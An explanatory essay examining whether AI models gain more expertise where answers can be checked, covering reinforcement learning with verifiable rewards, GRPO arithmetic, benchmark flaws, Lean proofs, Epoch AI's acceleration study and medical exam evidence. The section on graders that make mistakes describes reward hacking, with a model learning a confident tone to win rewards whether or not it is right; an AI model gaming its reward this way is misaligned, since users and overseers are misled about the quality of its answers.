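# Do AI models gain more expertise in fields where answers can be checked?

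## Checkable answers, formal rules and expert judgment

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text and produce text in reply. They have reached expert level in some fields well before others. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, on November 20, 2026. The legal test in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) has models produce complete pieces of legal work from a client's files. A day before the announcement, the best model met every requirement on only 27% of the tasks.

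There is little doubt that AI models are better in some fields than others. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) traces the usual name for this unevenness, "jagged intelligence," to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that general-purpose AI had improved most in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. A news summary, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, adds the natural sciences. The cause of the unevenness is an open question. Many people think it is that a computer can check a proof or a program but not a legal memo. To judge that explanation, one has to know roughly how models become good at anything.

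### How a model acquires expertise

Training has two main stages. In the first, a program runs the model over a huge amount of text, and the model predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next slightly more probable. Nobody teaches the model cardiology or number theory directly, but it cannot predict the end of a proof or a hospital discharge letter well without learning a good deal about proofs and diseases. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner describes this stage as a kind of imitation learning, since the model is trained to recreate the patterns in what people have written. People write down bad reasoning as well as good, so a model that predicts text accurately has to be able to produce both.

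The second stage is reinforcement learning, which is closer to practice. The model attempts a problem, the attempt gets a score, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. Metz describes a model working through thousands of math problems and learning which methods lead to the right answer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can supply the score by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code against tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For an essay or a legal memo, developers have to build a substitute, such as a second model that imitates human preferences. Metz reports that reinforcement learning works less well in creative writing, philosophy and some of the sciences, where it is harder to define what counts as good.

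Reinforcement learning also changed how models answer questions. "Reasoning models," of which the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 was an early example, write out their working before they answer. The amount of working is called thinking time (or test-time compute). More of it tends to help on problems with many steps, but it does little when the model lacks a fact it needs.

A model's skill in a field depends on what its training text contained about that field, how much practice its developers gave it there, and how long it thinks. Outsiders can't easily separate these factors. Programming, for example, has huge amounts of public text, an endless supply of problems with tests, and developers who badly want models that can program.

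### Benchmarks and expertise

Most of the evidence about which fields AI models have improved in comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Expertise is the broader ability to do a specialist's work on new cases, including those no test covers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes several reasons why test scores can be a poor guide to expertise. Models may score so high that a test can no longer tell them apart (saturation). They may have seen the questions during training (contamination), so that the score partly reflects memory. Even on a sound test, high scores may not translate into usefulness at work. Some test questions are also invalid. The report cites an analysis of nine widely used benchmarks by Truong and colleagues, and gives rates of invalid questions ranging from 2%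 on one mathematics test to 42% on another, a set of school word problems called GSM8K.

That 42% is probably higher than the share of bad questions in the whole test. The chart it comes from labels it "Precision@50," which normally means the share of bad items among the fifty questions that a screening method ranked most suspicious. Still, the worst case comes from school mathematics, where answers are as checkable as they ever get. Even there, someone has to write the answer key and can make mistakes.

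The scoring rule matters at least as much. The 27% on the legal test is the share of tasks on which Gemini 4 Argon's work met all the graders' criteria. The model scored 96.3% when each criterion was counted separately.

Comparing gains *between* fields is harder again, because ten points on a mathematics exam and ten points on a legal test are not the same amount of anything. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose to measure every score against people. Take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ (the typical spread of people's scores):

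z = (x − μ) / σ

Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with two tests, expressing each model's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the human average. On AIME, a mathematics competition exam with fifteen questions, their human group averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, its z-score was −1.02. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 on AIME and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1, so it gained about five times as much in puzzles as in mathematics. But a perfect AIME score would give a z-score of only 2.50, so the exam had almost no room left to show a gain. Two tests can't support much more than an illustration, but they show how easily a claim that one field has gained more than another can depend on which tests someone chose.

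### Two properties that people run together

People explaining why mathematics came first tend to confuse formalizability with checkability. A field is *formalizable* if people can write its problems and rules in a precise symbolic language that lets them tell valid steps from invalid ones. An answer is *checkable* (or verifiable) if people can easily and reliably determine whether it is correct using a program, a proof checker or a known reference answer.

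A proof in Lean has both properties. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed exhaustive checking down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an announcement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct one day after its release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs, some written by third parties and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

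A computer cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement has no valid proof, so the checker would reject any attempt to prove it. A valid proof of something less than the headline claim is more troublesome, because the checker accepts it. OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). Stating the Riemann hypothesis correctly was easy, because Mathlib, Lean's shared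 library, already contained a statement that experts had vetted.

A diagnosis can be checkable without being formal. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma weighs the look of a mole, its history and the patient's age, and no formal rules separate the valid steps in that reasoning from the invalid ones. A biopsy can still confirm or overturn the diagnosis, although it costs money, takes days and is imperfect, since pathologists sometimes disagree about a slide. The delay matters less for training a model. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that people can often make checking easy by doing some work in advance. A competition problem, for example, is trivial to mark once somebody has written the answer key. A hospital with ten thousand old cases and their biopsy reports already has something very like an answer key.

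Law, for its part, has regions that are largely formal, and a tax computation is the standard example. Once someone has settled the facts, the statute's thresholds and rates leave mostly arithmetic, which a program can do and can check. The judgment comes earlier, in deciding whether a worker is an employee or whether a dinner was a business expense. (Formal rules do not guarantee an easy check, either. The rules of chess are completely precise, and nobody can cheaply establish which opening move is best.)

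Whether a contract term is "reasonable" is neither a formal question nor a checkable one. Section 11 of the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a term to have been fair and reasonable given what the parties knew, or ought to have known, when they made the contract. In *Northern Electric Plc v Econofreight Heavy Transport Ltd* (2001), a 90-tonne transformer had toppled while a haulage company was moving it, and the company's standard conditions freed it from all liability unless the owner sued within a year. The trial judge ruled against the clause but admitted that weighing the considerations had not been straightforward. The Court of Appeal refused the company permission to appeal, relying on an earlier House of Lords decision in which Lord Bridge had said that judges will sometimes legitimately differ over such a question, and that it may then be impossible to call one view demonstrably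 right and the other demonstrably wrong.

One could mark a model against trial judges' rulings. A model that matched many of them would have shown that it can predict judges, which is a real skill but somewhat different from being right. Appeal courts provide a partial check because they intervene when a decision rests on a wrong principle or is plainly wrong, so lawyers can often identify a bad answer even where they cannot agree on the best one.

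A *judgment-heavy* field is one where much of the work resembles the transformer case, in that competent experts weigh incomplete or conflicting considerations and may reasonably disagree. Law and clinical medicine are both judgment-heavy, but parts of each are not. Working out a drug dose from a patient's weight, for example, is arithmetic. Mathematics also requires some judgment, such as deciding which problems are worth working on. The labels describe what is typical of a field, but models are trained and tested on individual questions. This mismatch causes a fair amount of confusion in arguments about which fields AI can master.

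### The verifiability hypothesis and its rivals

According to the *verifiability hypothesis*, the popular explanation for uneven progress, models gain more expertise in fields with checkable answers because developers can use those answers as training rewards. Wei proposes a bold version called "verifier's law," in which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Weiuses five criteria for verifiability: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. A diagnosis from a fresh biopsy is slow to check, and people don't all agree on what makes a contract term reasonable.

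People who defend the hypothesis do not all defend the same claim. It comes in three versions, each stronger than the one before:

1. Fields with checkable answers have gained more.
2. Fields with checkable answers gain more from the same amount of reinforcement learning.
3. Checkability itself is the cause of the difference, and not knowledge, data or investment.

Version 1 only describes a pattern, and the finding by Bengio and colleagues about mathematics and coding fits it. Version 1 could be true because developers spent more on training models in mathematics than in law. Equal training might then produce equal gains, which would make version 2 false. Version 2 could also be true while version 3 is false. Suppose the first stage of training leaves models knowing far more about code than about clinical practice. The same amount of reinforcement learning would then have more knowledge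 to build on in code, whether or not a computer could check the answers. A clean test of version 3 would hold knowledge, data and effort fixed and vary only the quality of the check.

Wei's own evidence is mostly about version 1, and it is weaker than it looks. Wei argues that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have so far solved most of them. But Wei also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-check benchmarks with which to compare models' success on the easy-to-check ones. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, suggest that RLVR may make models more uneven by improving them on particular tasks. They suggest the same of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers and which doesn't require a checker. They ran no experiments on either method. If both methods do have this effect,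 the cause may be narrow training of any sort, which would be evidence against version 3.

Four other explanations compete with the hypothesis, mainly with its third version. The first is that stored knowledge is the limit, at least in medicine, where models may fail because a fact is missing or wrong, which practice at reasoning cannot fix. The second is that the pattern comes from developers' choices about where to focus, or from a general ability that improves performance in all fields but shows up in some sooner than in others. The third is that judgment can itself be made checkable if experts list what a good answer must contain and a grader marks each point. The fourth is that part of the gap comes from how performance is measured, since an all-or-nothing grading rule, or a reference answer that half the experts would dispute, can keep a score low even when the work is good.

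## The case that checkable answers drive the gains

The verifiability hypothesis owes much of its popularity to two short essays from 2025, one by Jason Wei and one by Andrej Karpathy. Both AI researchers argue from how training works in practice. Neither essay contains an experiment, but the mechanism they describe is easy to work through with numbers, and there is some relevant evidence.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's three conditions

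Wei begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A hard sudoku might take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet like "Eat only bison and broccoli" (Wei's example) takes seconds to invent but would take years to test.

When answers are easy to check, a developer can turn the check into a training reward. Verifier's law is based on this, but Wei goes much further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei expects this within a few years for problems that meet all five conditions.

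Each condition helps training. If everyone agrees on what a good solution is (Wei's "objective truth"), the model gets consistent rewards. Fast checks that can run side by side allow more attempts. When the checks have little noise, high scores go to good work. A graded reward helps most when every attempt fails, because pass-or-fail marks would score an almost correct answer the same as a useless one. Wei admits that most benchmarks don't grade individual answers this way, though averaging pass-or-fail marks over many examples comes close.

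Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that makes guesses, checks them and improves on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. A program can check any proposed packing almost instantly and rank valid packings by the size of the outer hexagon. But AlphaEvolve is an odd example for a claim about expertise, which involves handling new cases. As Wei points out, the system only has to solve that one problem, and it doesn't matter whether anything it finds would help with another.

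*Life lessons from reinforcement learning* extends the argument to physical tasks, such as finding a better catalyst, as long as someone can measure the results quickly and at scale. So Wei's law also covers checkable results that aren't formal.

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, makes a historical comparison. Someone in the 1980s who wanted to know which jobs computers would take over should have asked whether a programmer could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For neural networks, Karpathy thinks the better question is whether anyone can verify the result. A model can then practice the task, as long as the practice environment meets three conditions:

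- It is resettable, so the model can start a new attempt.
- It is efficient, so the model can make many attempts.
- It is rewardable, so an automatic process can score each attempt.

Wei's list omits resetting, a condition that matters for medicine and law. A surgeon can't operate on the same patient twice to compare two techniques, and a barrister can't rerun a trial with a different opening speech. Old case files partly solve this, since a model can diagnose the same archived patient repeatedly. But the archive has no result if the model selects a scan that the patient's doctors never ordered.

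When a task fails these conditions, Karpathy thinks progress on it has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to generalize from elsewhere, "fingers crossed." Karpathy therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense. In a talk the following year (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*), Karpathy attributed the pattern to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care," and so partly accepted the rival explanation based on developers' choices.

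### How right-or-wrong marks change a model

Karpathy's review of 2025, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on a blog, describes RLVR as that year's major new stage of training. A widely used method for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, training goes through four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the attempts differ.
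2. A checker gives each attempt a reward r, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A program turns each reward into a weight A by comparing it with the rest of the group: A = (r − μ) / σ, where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation.
4. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers. Tokens in attempts with a positive weight become more likely and tokens in attempts with a negative weight become less likely, in proportion to the weight.

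(The full formula also has terms that keep each adjustment small and hold the model close to an earlier version of itself.)

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right three times. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5) / 8 = 0.484. Each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29. Each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The same arithmetic for other results shows how much depends on the mix:

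| Correct attempts out of 8 | Standard deviation σ | Weight of each correct attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

The rarer a success is, the larger the weight it gets. When all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

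Training gives every token in an attempt the same weight, which is crude. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out and reaches the right answer, training strengthens both mistakes. The method works because good steps appear in correct attempts more often than bad steps do, and the difference shows over many thousands of groups. The need for so many attempts is one reason easy checking matters so much.

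Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the standard deviation also sets the strength of the whole update. The update for a question equals σ multiplied by the average difference between the correct attempts and the wrong ones. An even split therefore teaches the most. They call a group with no disagreement "silent," and if the model's chance of success on each attempt is p, a group of G attempts is silent with probability

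p^G + (1 − p)^G

Fewer than 1% of groups of eight are silent when the model solves a problem half the time, but about 66% are when it solves the problem 5% of the time. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to discard silent groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of useful ones. With this change, the model reached the same performance sooner.

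Hard problems also need larger groups of attempts. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 attempts are enough to get 95% of the learning signal from a problem with a 50% success rate, but a problem with a 5% success rate needs 69. So developers have to check more attempts on the problems where a model has the most to learn. A developer with a free automatic checker can do that, but one who hires senior lawyers to read every attempt probably can't afford to.

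The arithmetic also shows a limit of the verifiability hypothesis. A model that never gets a question right learns nothing from it, however good the checker is. Wei says that in practice a model must first imitate its teachers to get its success rate above zero. Only then can it do better by learning from its own attempts than by copying theirs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) similarly reports that its model's pretraining text contained a good deal of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The later gains were therefore partly due to that text.

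### When the checker makes mistakes

DeepSeek-AI trained its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. An expert who spent ten minutes grading each one would need roughly 440 working years. Training on this scale for legal memos or treatment plans therefore requires an automatic grader, and automatic graders make mistakes on that kind of work.

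Take a grader that errs at random 20% of the time, in both directions. A correct attempt now earns 1 with probability 0.8, so its expected reward is 0.8. A wrong attempt earns 1 with probability 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.2. The gap between right and wrong has shrunk from 1 to 0.6. In general, the gap is

1 − (share of wrong attempts passed) − (share of correct attempts failed)

At 50% error in both directions, the gap is zero and the grader might as well toss a coin.

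In the example with three correct attempts out of eight, the average weights fall from +1.29 and −0.77 to about +0.79 and −0.47. Training still moves the model in the right direction on average, at about 60% of the strength, but a single group can easily move it the wrong way. If all eight attempts are wrong, an accurate checker produces no update, while this grader passes at least one of them 83% of the time and so rewards a wrong answer. Because the grader's mistakes are random, they don't favor any particular kind of wrong answer and tend to cancel out over many groups. A developer can recover the same signal-to-noise ratio by using roughly 1 / 0.6², or nearly three times, as many attempts.

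More attempts can't average away a grader's systematic error, and they make the model learn it faster. Suppose the grader is always right except that it also passes any answer written in a confident tone, and two of the five wrong attempts are confident. Five attempts now earn a reward of 1. Training strengthens the two confident wrong answers as much as the three correct ones, and does the same on later questions. The model writes more confidently and the grader passes more of its answers, until whole groups of attempts get full marks. Rewards are then high, but learning stops, and the model still writes in a confident tone whether or not it is right.

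DeepSeek-AI kept reward models, which are graders that imitate human preferences, out of R1-Zero's training because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long runs (reward hacking). It relied instead on answer keys and tests for mathematics and code. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, did need a reward model to make it more helpful in general conversation. DeepSeek-AI used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because using it for longer could lead to reward hacking.

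The best mechanistic argument for the hypothesis is that a reliable check lets a developer keep training a model for thousands of steps, while an unreliable one may be useful for only a few hundred before the model learns its weaknesses. This argument holds even if checkable fields don't give a stronger reward at the start. DeepSeek-AI concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

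However, GRPO does not require a checkable answer. In *DeepSeekMath*, the scores came from a learned reward model. The method accepts any number as a reward, so the gains depend on how well that number tracks quality and how long it keeps doing so during training.

### Scores before and after

If rewards from checkable answers drive the gains, models that predate such training should not show the familiar pattern of doing better in mathematics than in law. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, fits that expectation. According to OpenAI's technical report, it scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at around the 90th percentile. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for students in tenth grade and below, it scored 30 out of 150, between the 6th and 12th percentiles. The contest has 25 five-option questions worth six points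 each, so guessing every answer would also score 30 on average, and leaving every question blank, at 1.5 points each, would score 37.5.

The bar percentile was too high. In a 2024 re-analysis, Eric Martínez pointed out that it relied on a February sitting, when many of the candidates have already failed in July. He estimated that GPT-4 was around the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time, and around the 42nd on the essays. Even by these estimates, GPT-4 ranked far higher on the bar exam than on the AMC 10, although the two percentiles compare it with very different people, since students who enter a mathematics contest tend to like mathematics.

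Both exams had answer keys in 2023, at least for their multiple-choice questions, but having checkable answers did not by itself improve GPT-4's contest mathematics. If checkable answers drive the gains, the gains should come once developers use the checks as rewards on a large scale, and in mathematics they did. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest for students who do well on the AMC, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question 16 times and a program took the most common answer.

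This comparison is much cleaner than one between GPT-4 and a later model. DeepSeek-AI started from a single base model and gave it no human-written solutions to imitate, so reinforcement learning produced the change. However, the base model's training text included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up some of their ability indirectly. The model also learned to think for longer, going from hundreds of tokens to thousands. When DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an attempt late in the run, scores and length both jumped. Some of the gain therefore came from longer thinking, which might also help with legal problems.

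DeepSeek-AI also published scores from each stage of building the finished R1, which allow a rough comparison between kinds of reward. AIME and LiveCodeBench (a programming test) have checkable answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard measure how often a language model acting as judge prefers the tested model's reply to another reply.

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
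|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning focused on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After imitation of mixed examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After reinforcement learning that added preference rewards | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training on reasoning problems raised AIME scores by 15 points and did little for the conversational tests. Adding preference rewards raised the conversational scores and did little for AIME. The largest gains in the table, in its last row, were on answers that no program can check, which seems to count against the hypothesis. But DeepSeek-AI had trained its reward model on pairs of replies that another model judged using ArenaHard's own prompt format. Because the graders in training and testing were similar, some of the improvement may be skill at scoring well with that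 kind of grader. The table is good evidence that models improve at what their developers reward, but weaker evidence that they improve *more* when the reward is checkable.

Programming is a better comparison because the speed of checking varies within the same field. DeepSeek-AI reported that R1 was not much better than its predecessor at software engineering, which here means repairing real projects rather than solving contest problems. Those repairs could also be tested, but the tests took so long to run that DeepSeek-AI had done little reinforcement learning with them. Wei's condition of fast checking and Karpathy's condition of efficiency would predict this result. Software agents have improved a great deal since, and Karpathy describes a sharp change around December 2025, after which large pieces of generated code mostly came out fine.

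Karpathy also complains that the code those same agents write works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. When Karpathy wanted to make a small program as short and clear as possible, the models were unable to help. Karpathy guesses that the training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Tests can show that code runs, but not that it is pleasant to maintain. This is one expert's impression and not a measurement, but it fits the hypothesis, and the weakness is hard to explain by a lack of data or investment in programming.

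### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A before-and-after comparison for one model can't show whether the whole field sped up when developers adopted this kind of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study from April, looked for such a change in four measures of progress:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.
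- METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI used its logarithm.
- A mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several tests, ranging from school contests to research-level problems.
- An index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five submissions and no outside tools.

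Old mathematics tests are too easy for new models, and new ones are too hard for old models. To put them all on one scale, Epoch AI used a standard formula from educational testing. The probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Fitting these numbers to many models and questions together gives each model an ability score, even if no single test covers the whole period.

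Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which represents steady progress. Another used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third allowed at most one bend, at whatever date best fit the data. The other five were a line with a slight logarithmic upward bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Because a flexible curve will always fit the past well, Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. The broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, which included counting only record-setting models and counting only the main releases from three large companies.

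Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores, followed by a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

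The timing fits the verifiability hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Epoch AI notes that several things changed within the same few months. Developers trained models with more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power on each answer. Only the reinforcement learning has much to do with checkable answers.

Scores on WeirdML fitted a single straight line best, with no acceleration, even though a program grades the models' code automatically. This is evidence against reading verifier's law as a claim that checkability is enough. Epoch AI suggests that the tight limits on submissions and tools make WeirdML unlike anything that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. If that is right, progress on a checkable task speeds up only when developers train models on something fairly similar. The result may also be a statistical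 accident, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Epoch AI cautions that the three positive results come mostly from mathematics and programming, which companies have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to verify, so progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up in the same way. That suspicion is reasonable, but the study didn't measure progress in law or medicine. It therefore can't test version 1 of the hypothesis, that checkable fields have gained more, which requires comparing them with other fields. Legal work might have accelerated just as much after 2024, since a model can also write out its reasoning about a contract.

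This case is hard to judge partly because checkable answers make progress easier to see as well as easier to produce. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, reporting on a later post by Karpathy, describes the gains in code and mathematics as larger and "especially measurable" compared with those in writing or consulting. Models could improve a good deal in a field without a clean test before anyone could measure it. Epoch AI says that it would like to include other fields but needs benchmarks that span a wide range of model releases. Researchers also have little incentive to build such benchmarks. Wei's benchmark of microscope images of tissue attracted 40 citations and hardly any interest outside medical image analysis.

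A long series of results for law or medicine could settle version 1, but it could settle version 2 only if developers had put equal effort into training models in both kinds of field. To test version 3, that checkability itself causes the gains, a researcher could train copies of one model on the same problems, with the same number of attempts, and vary only how reliable the grading is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is one arm of that experiment, with nearly perfect grading.

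## The case that stored knowledge is the limit in medicine

Medicine offers a rough test of what happens when the field changes but the grading stays good. Exam boards and question banks have produced a huge number of multiple-choice questions with answer keys (one Indian collection, MedMCQA, has about 194,000), and a program can mark them as easily as it marks a mathematics contest. If good grading were all that mattered, training should improve models as much on medical exams as in contest mathematics. People who think stored knowledge is the limit expect a smaller improvement on medical exams, because they think models most often lack facts in medicine, and thinking for longer does not supply them.

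A question is *knowledge-bound* if a model misses it mainly because it lacks a fact or has one wrong. It is *reasoning-bound* if the model has the facts but fails to combine them correctly. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu et al., 2025) gives examples of both. One question asks which element causes a livestock disease called blind staggers, and a model either knows it is selenium or doesn't. Another describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbor's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are tiny. To choose a treatment, the model has to connect those signs with pesticide poisoning and then remember the antidote, so even a reasoning question needs facts.

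Contest mathematics requires fewer memorized facts than medicine, and a solver who forgets a formula can often derive it again, which isn't possible with a medical fact such as one about selenium. If this account is right, extra thinking time will keep helping on questions limited by reasoning but soon stop helping on those limited by knowledge.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, proved a version of this for "arbitrary facts," which nobody could infer from anything else. A stranger's birthday is one. Let A be the right answer and R the answer that a model gives after any amount of thinking without outside help. Then

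I(A; R) ≤ I(A; model)

where I is the number of bits of information that one thing reveals about another. Thinking can only rework what training has already stored. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely answers,

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; model) + 1) / log₂ m

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. If the training text revealed nothing about the date, I is 0, and the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. (The bound is loose. A pure guess is wrong 364 times in 365.)

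Not much of medicine is this arbitrary. A student who forgets that beta blockers slow the heart can work it out from the fact that they block adrenaline. Thinking may also help a model recall a stored fact that a quick answer missed, which is consistent with the theorem because the fact was already in the model. The theorem shows that a knowledge limit can exist, but how much of medicine it covers has to be measured.

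### Sorting exam questions

Thapa and colleagues built a classifier to sort medical questions into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy ones. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on questions from MedXpertQA, a difficult test whose creators had labeled each question as one or the other. On 100 held-out questions, half of each kind, the classifier agreed with the expert labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert agreed with them 79% of the time. The classifier therefore did about as well as the expert, but the boundary between the two kinds is fuzzy. It is also partly related to length, since a rule based only on word count got 72%.

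They then ran the classifier on 11 benchmarks with a total of 12,609 questions, and it labeled only 32.8% as reasoning-heavy. The share ranged from about 4% on some tests to 98% on MedBullets, a set of practice questions, so the overall figure depends a lot on which tests they included. Still, the result means a model could raise its average on the usual medical tests a good deal just by knowing more.

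Thapa and colleagues scored a range of models on both kinds of question. The models included HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

| Model | Knowledge-heavy (%) | Reasoning-heavy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly | 48.4 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
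| Llama-3.1-8B, told to think step by step | 56.9 | 40.7 | 16.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 56.9 | 44.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 58.5 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 11.0 |
| o4-mini | 77.0 | 68.9 | 8.1 |

The knowledge account has trouble explaining this result. If missing facts were the main obstacle, we would expect models to do worst on the questions that test facts, but every model here did better on those than on the reasoning questions. Thapa and colleagues consider reasoning the more fundamental weakness, because a model can look up a fact but can't look up how to weigh a confusing set of symptoms.

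The gap is probably much smaller than it looks, though. MedXpertQA, which is hard for both kinds of question, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. DeepSeek-R1 answered 93.2% of the knowledge questions correctly on MedQA, a test modeled on the US medical licensing exam, but only 37.5% of those on MedXpertQA. If it had done exactly as well on the reasoning questions as on the knowledge questions within each test, its overall reasoning score would have been about 66%, close to the 64.3% it actually scored. So the mix of tests accounts for more than nine of the eleven points, and the scores in the table are weak evidence on whether facts or reasoning are the main limit.

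Comparing gains in scores is more useful than comparing the scores themselves, but the evidence from gains is mixed. o4-mini is a reasoning model, and the older GPT-4o is not. o4-mini scored 10.4 points higher on reasoning questions but only 4.0 points higher on knowledge questions. We would expect this if stored knowledge were the limit, although the two models differ in other ways too. But telling Llama to think step by step added 8.5 points on knowledge questions and only 4.7 on reasoning questions. The most likely explanation is that a small model has more stored knowledge than it can produce immediately, and writing a little first helps it retrieve that knowledge.

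Thapa and colleagues also started each model's reply with a sentence that proposed a wrong answer and expressed doubt about it, then let the model continue. The accuracy of MedReason, another small medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, so it must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 26% of the questions. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses, but in most cases the model presumably had the necessary facts stored and still answered wrongly. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, and o4-mini's barely fell.

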